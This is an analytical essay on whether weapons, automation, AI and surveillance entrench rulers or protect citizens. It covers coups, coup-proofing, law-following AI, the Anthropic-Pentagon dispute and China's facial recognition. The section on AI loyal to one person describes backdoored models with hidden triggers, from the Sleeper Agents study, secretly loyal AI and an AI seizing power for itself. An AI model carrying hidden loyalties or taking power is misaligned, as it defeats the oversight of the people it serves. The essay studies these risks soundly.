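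Way and Weeks explain why such a weapon might appeal to dictators who have concentrated power in their own hands. A dictator who fears invasion needs a good army, but competent generals with troops under them can remove him. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he restricted communication between his senior officers, which made joint planning and even basic training almost impossible. A nuclear programme avoids this dilemma because it gives the new military power to scientists, who command no soldiers. Foreign governments also have to worry about who would get the warheads if the regime collapsed.

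Their figures fit this account. Between 1946 and 2009, personal dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 or 7 per cent of their years in power, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.7 or 2.1 per cent for all other governments. The difference suggests that personal dictators want the weapons more, or have fewer people around them who can object. It can't show that the weapons keep anyone in power, and Saddam and Gaddafi both sought them but lost power without obtaining them.

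### Arsenals that did not save their owners

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. That August, a group of senior officials confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house and cut his communications. The group included the defence minister, who held one of the country's nuclear briefcases, but nuclear weapons were no use against the crowds around the Russian parliament. Troops did not storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union at an end. No foreign army had crossed the border, so the arsenal had arguably protected Soviet society from invasion, though it had not preserved the political order.

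South Africa's white-minority government began its weapons programme in the early 1970s and built six bombs. In the 1980s it faced strikes, uprisings in the black townships, sanctions, and foreign banks that refused to renew its loans. It could not sensibly respond to any of these with a nuclear threat. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled around the time he opened negotiations with the African National Congress, which in 1994 won the first election open to all races.

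South Africa is a weaker test than the Soviet Union, because its government kept its bombs secret and gave them up before it gave up power. The danger from abroad was also receding, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. Pakistan is a plainer example of the limits of nuclear weapons at home. Its army overthrew the elected prime minister in October 1999, seventeen months after the country's first nuclear tests. Most dictators who fall are likewise removed by insiders or their own security forces, though a popular nuclear programme may help to keep an army loyal.

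The Soviet case alone refutes the idea that a nuclear arsenal guarantees a regime's survival, and with it the strongest reading of Orwell's second claim. Estimating how much an arsenal helps is far harder. Downes's 120 removals fell within roughly 15,000 country-years (one country for one year), so a country's average risk of a removal was a little under 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with no special protection would have about an 85 per cent chance of going the twenty years since North Korea's first test without one.

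North Korea was in more danger than the average country. Since 2003 the United States has attacked several other hostile governments, including those of Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that nuclear weapons deter attack. But nuclear states differ from the others in many other ways. Most were already great powers or had strong allies before they built the bomb, and North Korea had both its artillery and a treaty with China.

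### Stopping the missile instead of threatening revenge

A nuclear deterrent works by making an attacker expect to suffer. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* notes that some theorists therefore call nuclear weapons "the ultimate defensive weapon". A deterrent cannot stop a missile in flight, whereas an interceptor destroys the incoming weapon. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, protects people from short-range rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and the battery fires only if the rocket threatens a populated area or an important site.

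Residents benefit from interceptors even when deterrence has failed. Outside experts generally agree that Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. Iran still fired missiles at Israeli towns in June 2025, killing 28 people (Nikounazar and Yee, 2025, *Iran casts cease-fire as proof that its military has prevailed*). Israel relied mainly on its longer-range interceptors, Arrow and David's Sling, to stop such missiles.

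Iron Dome is a nearly pure example of defensive technology that serves a whole society. It protects supporters and opponents of the government in the same street, and its radar scans the sky rather than monitoring residents. The government still decides which places count as populated. During the 2014 Gaza war, residents of Bedouin villages that the state did not recognise went to Israel's Supreme Court because the system treated their land as open ground.

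Interceptors can also make attack easier. Kallenborn points out that tactical defences may protect an invading force from the people it is invading. At a larger scale, a government that expects to stop most of the missiles fired back at it may be more willing to bomb another country.

A dictator's air defences protect nearby people from bombs and the dictator from foreign intervention. NATO's campaign in Libya opened with more than a hundred cruise missiles, aimed largely at air-defence sites. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, observes that an attacker who disables air defences even briefly can do far more damage to everything else. He expects laser and microwave weapons to make the defender's task easier, because a defender can draw on the national power grid while an attacker has to carry a power supply. His article deals with wars between major powers, and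 he says these weapons still face many problems. If they became cheap and reliable, though, a government might be able to keep foreign aircraft out without building nuclear weapons.

### Iran after its air defences failed

Iran's government has twice lost control of its airspace since June 2025. In the twelve-day war that month, Israeli aircraft destroyed its air defences and killed much of its senior military command, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Iranian authorities counted at least 600 dead. Telegraph India's *Which way is the Islamic Republic bound?* describes how the campaign nearly dislodged the government but stopped short of killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel also bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where the government holds political detainees.

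Iranians rose up some months later. According to Ali (2026), in *How is the Iranian regime still standing?*, the protests began on 28 December 2025, as prices rose and the currency collapsed, and soon turned against clerical rule. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, estimates that the crackdown killed more than 7,000 people.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, after the worst of that crackdown. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties (Bennett, 2026, *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). The strikes killed Khamenei and dozens of other leaders. By the ceasefire of 8 April, they had destroyed Iran's air defences and almost all of its navy (WXXI News, 2026, *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*). The World Health Organization puts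 the number of Iranians killed at 3,375.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had spoken of creating the conditions for Iranians to overthrow the regime. Instead, Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded his father, and other men replaced the dead commanders. Six months after the war began, the Iran analyst Alex Vatanka told WXXI News that the regime's control remained solid. The United Nations counted at least 56 executions on national security charges since mid-March, 27 of them linked to the earlier protests. Ali attributes the regime's survival to security forces that stayed united and a divided opposition.

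Iran's regime has survived, but the economy has suffered. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* puts inflation at 89.8 per cent and forecasts that the economy will shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026, although the International Monetary Fund forecast a smaller contraction of 5.4 per cent. The Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime at home, has gained influence over clerics and civilian officials. Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public by late October, so it is hard to know who is in charge.

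Other governments fell when the attackers had forces on the ground. American troops occupied Baghdad in 2003, and Libyan rebels advanced behind NATO's air strikes in 2011. Iran in 2026 faced neither an invading army nor an organised armed revolt, and its government had crushed the protesters weeks before the bombing began. Venezuela's ruling party also stayed in office after American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president took over.

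On this small sample, working air defences would have done more to save Khamenei's life than to secure his government's hold on the population. They would also have saved many ordinary Iranians, including people who wanted him gone. The war also weakens the usual argument from North Korea. Bennett notes that to carry out its threat to end the Kim regime, Washington would have to do what it failed to do in Tehran, with worse intelligence on where the leaders are. Kim's government might therefore have outlasted a bombing campaign even without a nuclear weapon.

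Vatanka doesn't think street protests alone can bring down a government so willing to kill. He says its opponents would have to win over people inside the regime, including members of the security forces.

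## Soldiers, police and their automation

Vatanka advises the Iranian opposition to win over members of the security forces. The same advice would suit the opponents of almost any ruler, because nobody can coerce a country alone. Even a king with a castle or a president with a nuclear arsenal needs guards, police and soldiers who obey him, and these people are the oldest form of protection for rulers.

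Soldiers, police and officials can also refuse to carry out a ruler's orders. Political scientists call this defection, whether those who refuse join his opponents or just stay in barracks. Although the ruler is formally in control, in practice everyone who carries a weapon for him holds a small share of that control. A castle wall protects whoever is behind it, but a guard can turn against the ruler he protects. The Praetorian Guard, which existed to protect Rome's emperors, murdered Pertinax in AD 193 and auctioned his throne.

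### How autocrats lose power

Insiders remove far more dictators than crowds do. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. How they fell is known for 303 of them. Members of the regime removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

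Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, a broader use of the word than usual. They include Nikita Khrushchev's removal by party colleagues in 1964 and Kwame Nkrumah's removal by officers in Ghana in 1966. The figure is good evidence that a dictator's associates are dangerous to him, but it doesn't show how often the army was responsible.

Coups and uprisings also overlap in practice. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in the provinces, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik treats this as a popular uprising, but the protesters would probably have lost if the army had kept obeying. Unlike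 a coup, which needs a few people near the top to act against the ruler, an uprising can succeed because many people further down do nothing to defend him.

The proportions may have shifted since the Cold War. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* extends Svolik's data to 2012 and finds that the share of ousted autocrats removed by revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent. The share removed by coups fell from as much as half in the 1960s and 1970s to under a tenth. Revolts accounted for a quarter of removals from 2010 to 2012, but that period is short and includes the Arab Spring. The decline in coups was not permanent, as officers have since taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

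### When unarmed crowds win

The best-known figures on popular movements come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), which counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to bring down a government or win independence for a territory. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak, even if the country slid back into dictatorship some years later.

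Chenoweth attributes the difference largely to size. Unarmed campaigns attract more people than guerrilla armies do, and more kinds of people, which gives them more ways to reach those the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, the security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Defection can also begin outside the security forces. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

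Chenoweth argues that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones even after allowing for the type of regime, its use of repression and its military capacity. But people may still choose peaceful methods mainly where the government is already weak in ways that researchers can't measure. Organisers may know, for example, that the local garrison is wavering.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65 per cent in the 1990s, but has since fallen below 34 per cent. The rate for violent campaigns is 8 per cent. Governments have become better at finding organisers before they act, and at infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence. Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after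 2010, and organisers now rely heavily on demonstrations while neglecting strikes.

The success rate may have fallen partly because more campaigns were attempted. The 2010s saw 96 new nonviolent campaigns, while the previous record for a decade was 60. A third of 96 is slightly more than half of 60, so a lower success rate need not mean that fewer governments fell. The figures also stop too early to include Bangladesh, where in August 2024 the army's commanders decided not to fire on crowds defying a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country.

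### Coup-proofing and its price

A ruler who strengthens his army against crowds also makes it more dangerous to himself. Svolik describes this as a moral hazard in which the resources that let soldiers suppress the opposition also let them act against the regime, and once a ruler can't do without them, they can demand privileges. Coup-proofing refers to the measures a ruler takes to keep his own armed forces from removing him.

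James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) gives the standard account of how rulers guard against coups, based on Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers there gave relatives and members of their own sect or tribe the posts that matter most in a coup. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the officers, the public and each other. The second army had to be loyal and close enough to the capital to hold the important buildings until other units concluded that the plot was failing, but it didn't have to be able to win a war against the regular army.

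Armies fight worse when rulers protect themselves in this way, as Saddam Hussein did by limiting communication between his generals. Officers chosen for loyalty may also be poor commanders. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam relaxed some of these measures only after his forces had performed badly for much of the war with Iran and lost the Faw peninsula in 1986. He then let selected units train seriously and promoted more of their officers on merit, and in 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days.

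Somebody also has to command the second army. Hafez al-Assad of Syria gave his brother Rifaat the Defence Companies, a heavily armed force based around Damascus. After Hafez fell ill, Rifaat sent his troops into the streets of the capital in early 1984. The brothers came close to civil war before Hafez recovered and sent Rifaat abroad.

Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had removed his own predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and poorly equipped, as Svolik notes, to guard against a coup. The army never overthrew him. But when the protests of January 2011 became too large for his police, he had no loyal army to call on, and he left for Saudi Arabia.

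### A numerical example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler has 100 units and needs at least 60 to obey to clear the streets. Each unit obeys with probability 0.55, independently of the rest. On average 55 will obey, and his chance of getting at least 60 is about 18 per cent. Small changes in morale greatly change that chance. It would be about 3 per cent if each unit obeyed with probability 0.5, and about 54 per cent at 0.6.

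He then replaces 50 of the units with machines that always obey. Now he needs only 10 of the remaining 50, and on average 27 or 28 will obey. The chance that fewer than 10 obey is less than one in ten million, so their reluctance is very unlikely to stop him.

Real soldiers, however, do not decide independently. They watch each other, and few want to be the last to fire on a crowd that is about to win, or the first to disobey a ruler who is about to survive. Suppose that on half of all days they expect him to survive and each unit obeys with probability 0.9, while on the other half they think he is finished and each obeys with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.55. Without machines he now succeeds about half the time, because nearly all units obey on the good days and only about 20 do on the bad days. With 50 machines he also succeeds on 56 per cent of the bad days, so his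 overall chance rises to about 78 per cent. The machines still help him a great deal, but a mass defection can bring him down despite them.

In the extreme case, the soldiers either all obey, with probability 0.55, or all refuse. Fifty machines then leave the ruler's chance of success at 55 per cent, because he still needs ten human units. Ten more machines would replace those units, and no mutiny could stop him. An outsider who judged the danger by the effect of the first fifty machines would badly underestimate the effect of the next ten.

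Machines can fail together too. If all 50 run the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault or an intruder disables them all, he fails whenever that happens, even if every soldier obeys. That would cut his chance of success in the independent case from near certainty to about 90 per cent. But the machines might also make the soldiers more likely to obey, because a conscript who expects the machines to win anyway has less reason to risk refusing.

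### AI that answers to one person

Heather Roff made an early version of this argument on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She started from the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. A ruler would not need to reward autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. If he linked them to systems that track people's movements and online activity, he could intimidate his coalition as well as the public. Roff accepted that institutions consist of people who want something in return for their support, but thought automated repression could weaken this constraint on a ruler.

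A reader's comment under her post described a nearer possibility, in which people operate riot-control robots remotely. A ruler would need fewer operators than riot police, and could check the operators' digital records to see who had hesitated. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could supervise them. In the example, this raises the probability that each unit obeys, without replacing any units with fully autonomous machines. Because the robots would not need the protection that officers do, they could also take more risks and use less lethal force, and so produce fewer martyrs.

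Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technical experts, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group might not need them. The risk therefore extends beyond weapons to the automation of planning, administration, hacking and weapons research.

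The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one person. As a government automates its offices and armed forces, somebody has to decide whose instructions the systems follow when instructions conflict. A president could demand that they follow his, and justify this by citing efficiency or national security. The obstacles would be legal and political, since officials and legislators could see what he was doing.

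Hidden loyalty would be harder to stop. A senior executive, a foreign intelligence service or an engineer with enough access could train a system that appeared to serve an institution but secretly served somebody else. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, provides some experimental support for this. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers had planted a simple trigger, and a loyalty that had to survive years of ordinary use and inspection would be harder to build. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that AI systems that help develop their successors could pass such a loyalty on.

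The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The leaders of an AI company, or officials working with them, might for a time control a system far better than anyone else's. They could run many copies of it to plan a takeover or break into military networks. Companies already limit access to some of their strongest cyber models for safety reasons, but these limits also leave fewer outsiders able to detect or resist abuse.

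A LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to take over a country has to trust the AI during the takeover, and can't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. If the AI had its own aims, it could take power for itself. This risk may deter a cautious plotter, though many rulers have trusted guards who later killed them.

### Robots and drones in 2026

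Existing machines are far from replacing an army or a police force. In the war in Ukraine, both sides use enormous numbers of drones, as well as ground robots that carry supplies, lay mines and sometimes take part in assaults. People still operate most of them, although software can increasingly guide a drone to its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. No government is publicly known to control crowds with armed machines that choose their own targets.

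Governments have used remotely operated weapons against opponents at home. When rebels from the Tigray region advanced toward Ethiopia's capital in late 2021, foreign-made drones helped the government drive them back. In Haiti, a task force created by the prime minister has used small explosive drones since March 2025 to attack the gangs that control most of Port-au-Prince, and has also killed bystanders. Both governments faced armed groups rather than unarmed crowds, but in each case a small number of operators did work that the government didn't have enough willing and able soldiers or police to do.

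An older example from Syria shows that combat robots can perform worse in the field than on paper. According to *Swords and Shields*, Russia's unmanned combat vehicle, the Uran-9, had trouble spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors and weapons while moving. Its remote control also had a shorter range than expected.

Governments have put language models in military offices sooner than they have put robots on the streets. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff mostly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort through large amounts of intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. An analyst who does such work can object to an order, delay it or leak it to a journalist. If software takes over the work, the government has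 fewer people who might do so, even though all its soldiers are still human.

### Suppliers and technicians

Even a machine that never disobeys depends on people who might, because somebody has to charge its batteries, repair it, reload it and install its updates. A technician can sabotage it without confronting an officer in the street. A few dozen technicians may keep hundreds of machines running, so each has more influence than an ordinary soldier. But there are far fewer technicians than soldiers, so the ruler can more easily pay them well and watch them. He could also hire foreigners, who are less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

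Few countries can make their own advanced chips, and many buy their drones abroad. The supplier may then have some control over the buyer, because it can withhold spare parts or new software. But this helps the ruler's subjects only if the supplier cares how he treats them. Ethiopia's government had several foreign sources of drones in 2021, so it probably would not have been stopped if one had refused to supply it.

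Software creates another weakness. *Swords and Shields* notes that researchers have misled self-driving cars by putting stickers on a stop sign, and that interference could in an extreme case make autonomous weapons fire on their own side. It suggests that such unreliability favours defenders, who know the ground and can alter it. In an uprising, a district's residents would have that advantage over the machines entering it. But few protesters have the skills to break into a military network, and a foreign state that did it for them would have its own reasons.

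These dependencies would weaken if AI and robots could repair machines, manage supplies and write secure software themselves. For now, these dependencies make a fully obedient force unlikely, but judging by the numerical example, a ruler may not need one.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Another reply is to build machines that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their users tell them to break one. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. Governments are a central concern because a public official can refuse a criminal order, and a government that replaced its officials with henchmen would remove that check.

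Law-following machines would reverse the result of the numerical example. If a ruler gives an unlawful order and all 50 machines refuse, he has at most 50 units and needs 60, so he fails even if every soldier obeys. A general trying to overthrow an elected government would fail for the same reason. AI systems could also help prevent a coup by detecting unauthorised troop movements or checking other systems for hidden loyalties. Under a decent constitution, law-following machines would therefore protect citizens from their government as well as protecting the lawful government from plotters.

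South Korea shows what refusal can achieve and how hard it can be to judge whether an order is lawful. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers did not remove them, and 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. A law-following robot would have found an order to remove the lawmakers fairly easy to judge, since the constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote. Orders earlier that evening would have been harder to judge, because presidents may declare martial law in some emergencies, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule that Yoon had acted unlawfully.

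Sometimes the people seizing power produce the legal documents that authorize it. When Myanmar's army took over in February 2021, it detained the president, and a vice-president the military had chosen became acting president. He then signed a declaration of emergency that transferred power to the army's commander. An armed machine that checked only for the right signature would have obeyed the commander. A machine that also checked whether the signer had the authority to sign would have had to decide for itself who the legitimate president was, and many governments would not want an armed machine making that decision.

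Law-following AI offers little protection against a dictator who can change the law, or whose courts and legislature approve whatever the government does. Whoever controls the AI's training can also remove its refusals to follow illegal orders. Human soldiers sometimes refuse lawful orders because they think them wrong, but an AI that followed the law exactly would carry those orders out.

### A supplier refuses the Pentagon

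In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic went to court over two uses of AI that bear directly on domestic power. The defence department, now also called the Department of War, had started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the department insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses". In this account, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

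Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Pentagon used Claude through software from Palantir, a contractor, and an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive about Claude's role in the operation. BGR reports that senior defence officials took offence. Claude was then the only AI model authorised to handle classified information, which gave Anthropic unusual bargaining power, but the talks still broke down.

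In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let his department bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days earlier he had proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology.

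In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found the proposal to compel the company inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law before Lin covers interference by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers interference by "any person" and, on the majority's reading, requires no hostile intent.

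The appeals ruling matters for law-following AI because the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court cited occasions on which the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. On this reasoning, a refusal built into a model can count as a security risk. The government would have less reason to object to a model that refused only unlawful orders, since it had asked for lawful uses. But the government and Anthropic could still disagree about what was lawful, and a model that had to act would have to follow one side's view.

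Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal has hurt both sides somewhat, but it hasn't stopped the Pentagon from using AI. Other companies moved quickly to take over the work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war activities. One supplier's refusal protects the public only if rivals also refuse, or if their products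 are much worse.

Michael argues that the department's contractors develop weapons, so a company that forbids such work is a risk to their supply chain. Many people would also object to a private company deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do, since voters can't remove its executives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but also dislikes the arrangement. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on closed-door contract talks between military officials and an AI company, and he wants Congress to legislate. A statute against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and give a law-following model a clear reason to refuse to help with it.

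## Surveillance and facial recognition

Preventive repression means stopping opposition before it becomes public, by watching and detaining the people likely to organise it. A ruler depends on his soldiers most when a crowd has filled the streets and they must decide whether to shoot. If his police can find the organisers weeks earlier, the crowd may never form, and the soldiers may never face that decision.

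Surveillance is much older than computers, but it used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, points out that such a large bureaucracy is costly and may itself threaten the dictator. Digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to disguise.

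### From the camera to the cell

To catch an organiser early, police have to collect records, identify the people in them, link the records, rank the suspects and detain somebody. AI greatly reduces the work needed for some of these steps and hardly affects others.

Cameras record faces, phones reveal their position to nearby masts, and payment apps record who paid whom. Companies run many of these systems for their own purposes, so a government may need only a law or a purchase order to get the records. AI lets police use footage that nobody would have had time to watch, though it doesn't make the cameras' poles and cables cheaper.

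Facial recognition identifies the people in the footage. The software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, calculated so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares this list with the lists for a set of identity photographs and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold the operator chooses. A looser threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also wrongly matches more strangers who look like them. Identification used to require an officer with a good memory for faces, and it is probably the step where AI has cut costs most. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which police in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

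An identity number can link a face to an address, a phone and a train ticket. China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998, needed only ordinary databases to link such records before facial recognition worked well. According to Xu, local police have a database of residents and a separate list of people they consider a threat. Scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports read identity cards. If a petitioner (someone taking a complaint to higher authorities) is on the list and books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

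Software can also rank suspects by their contacts, travel and posts. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes how Chinese officials use such data to anticipate protests and act before they start. AI makes ranking cheap, though not necessarily accurate. An arrest still takes officers, a vehicle and a cell, and AI saves money there only by reducing wasted trips.

After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian police moved from identifying people after protests, as Buterin described, to intercepting them before they could demonstrate. In a 2023 interview for the Human Rights Foundation, the interviewer described a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which found that cameras and facial recognition had played a part in hundreds of arrests.

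### A model of preventive repression

Digital technology helps opponents to organise and helps the police to find them, so its overall effect isn't obvious. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) models this as a game between a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and at the same time the group chooses how much to put into organising. More prevention raises the probability S that the police stop the group before it can challenge the government. If the police fail, more organising raises the probability G that the group brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S) × G. Effort takes resources on both sides, and better technology reduces the resources each side needs for a given level of effort.

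A government that expects its opponents to organise more does more prevention, whereas opponents who expect more prevention organise less, because the police are more likely to thwart their efforts. Better technology gives the government two reasons to do more prevention, since prevention becomes easier and the opponents become more dangerous. It gives the opponents reasons both to organise more and to organise less. Dragu and Lupu prove that prevention always increases, while organising can increase or decrease.

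They illustrate this with simple formulas in which S equals the government's effort, G equals the opposition's effort, and the cost of either is the effort squared divided by 2t, where t is the level of technology. The government's effort then settles at t²/(1 + t²) and the opposition's at t/(1 + t²). These values follow from the formulas:

| Technology (t) | Chance that police stop the group early | Opposition's effort | Chance that the government falls |
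|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |

Up to a level of about 0.58, better technology puts the government in more danger. Beyond that, it makes the government safer.

The table also shows how visible violence can fall while control tightens. Governments mostly shoot people after a movement has formed, and the group gets past the police 94 per cent of the time at a technology level of 0.25, but only 20 per cent at a level of 2. A country at the higher level would probably have fewer dead protesters and many more people under watch or in detention. Dragu and Lupu suggest that this may partly explain why governments' records on killing and torture have improved in recent decades, and an organisation that counted only violent abuses would miss the shift to surveillance and detention.

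Facial recognition helps the police much more than it helps protesters. When a technology lowers only the government's costs, every improvement makes the government safer. With the same formulas, raising the technology's level from 1 to 2 cuts the government's chance of falling from 25 per cent to 11 per cent. A messaging app that helped only the opposition would still lead to more prevention, because the government would respond to the greater threat. A government able to choose would therefore welcome facial recognition and block the app.

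The model can't show whether Russia or Iran has passed the turning point, because nobody can measure a country's level of technology on its scale. The figure of 0.58 comes from formulas that Dragu and Lupu chose for convenience. The result that prevention increases doesn't depend on those formulas, but it could fail if arrests made enough people angry enough to join the opposition. Arrests never have this effect in the model, and the police appear only as a cost to the government, so they can't refuse to act.

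### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They then compared prefectures (administrative areas usually centred on a city) quarter by quarter.

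When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it more than preparing for it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues isolated the part of unrest predictable from local weather on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep a crowd at home, but it probably has little to do with the police budget. This method gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38, but it involves a random step, and the median estimate from 100 repetitions was 0.24, close to the simpler result.

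Police forces that bought more of this software later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of those they hired worked in skilled desk jobs. This change in staffing may matter as much to a worried ruler as the software itself, because he would rely on fewer people to face a crowd.

Beraja and colleagues found that weather that tends to bring people out had less effect on unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. They used weather because police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would not show whether it works. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible.

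The suppliers gained too. Beraja and colleagues counted a police contract as politically motivated if it came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The firm was also three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that firms benefited from access to police data as well as from the money.

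These results don't show how the systems reduced unrest. Police may have detained the organisers, people may have been too frightened to come out, or protesters may have gone to the next prefecture. A contract doesn't show how the police used what they bought, and censorship keeps some protests out of the news, although another source gave similar counts. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, after their data end, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. The government dropped most restrictions within weeks, though police tracked down some protesters through their phones.

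### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people it doesn't want to arrest. Xu imagines a ruler who can't tell radicals, who might start a protest, from moderates, who would only join one. He therefore can't target the radicals for arrest, but he can spend on welfare for everybody, so that the moderates are content and the radicals have few followers. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper, and he has less reason to keep everyone else happy.

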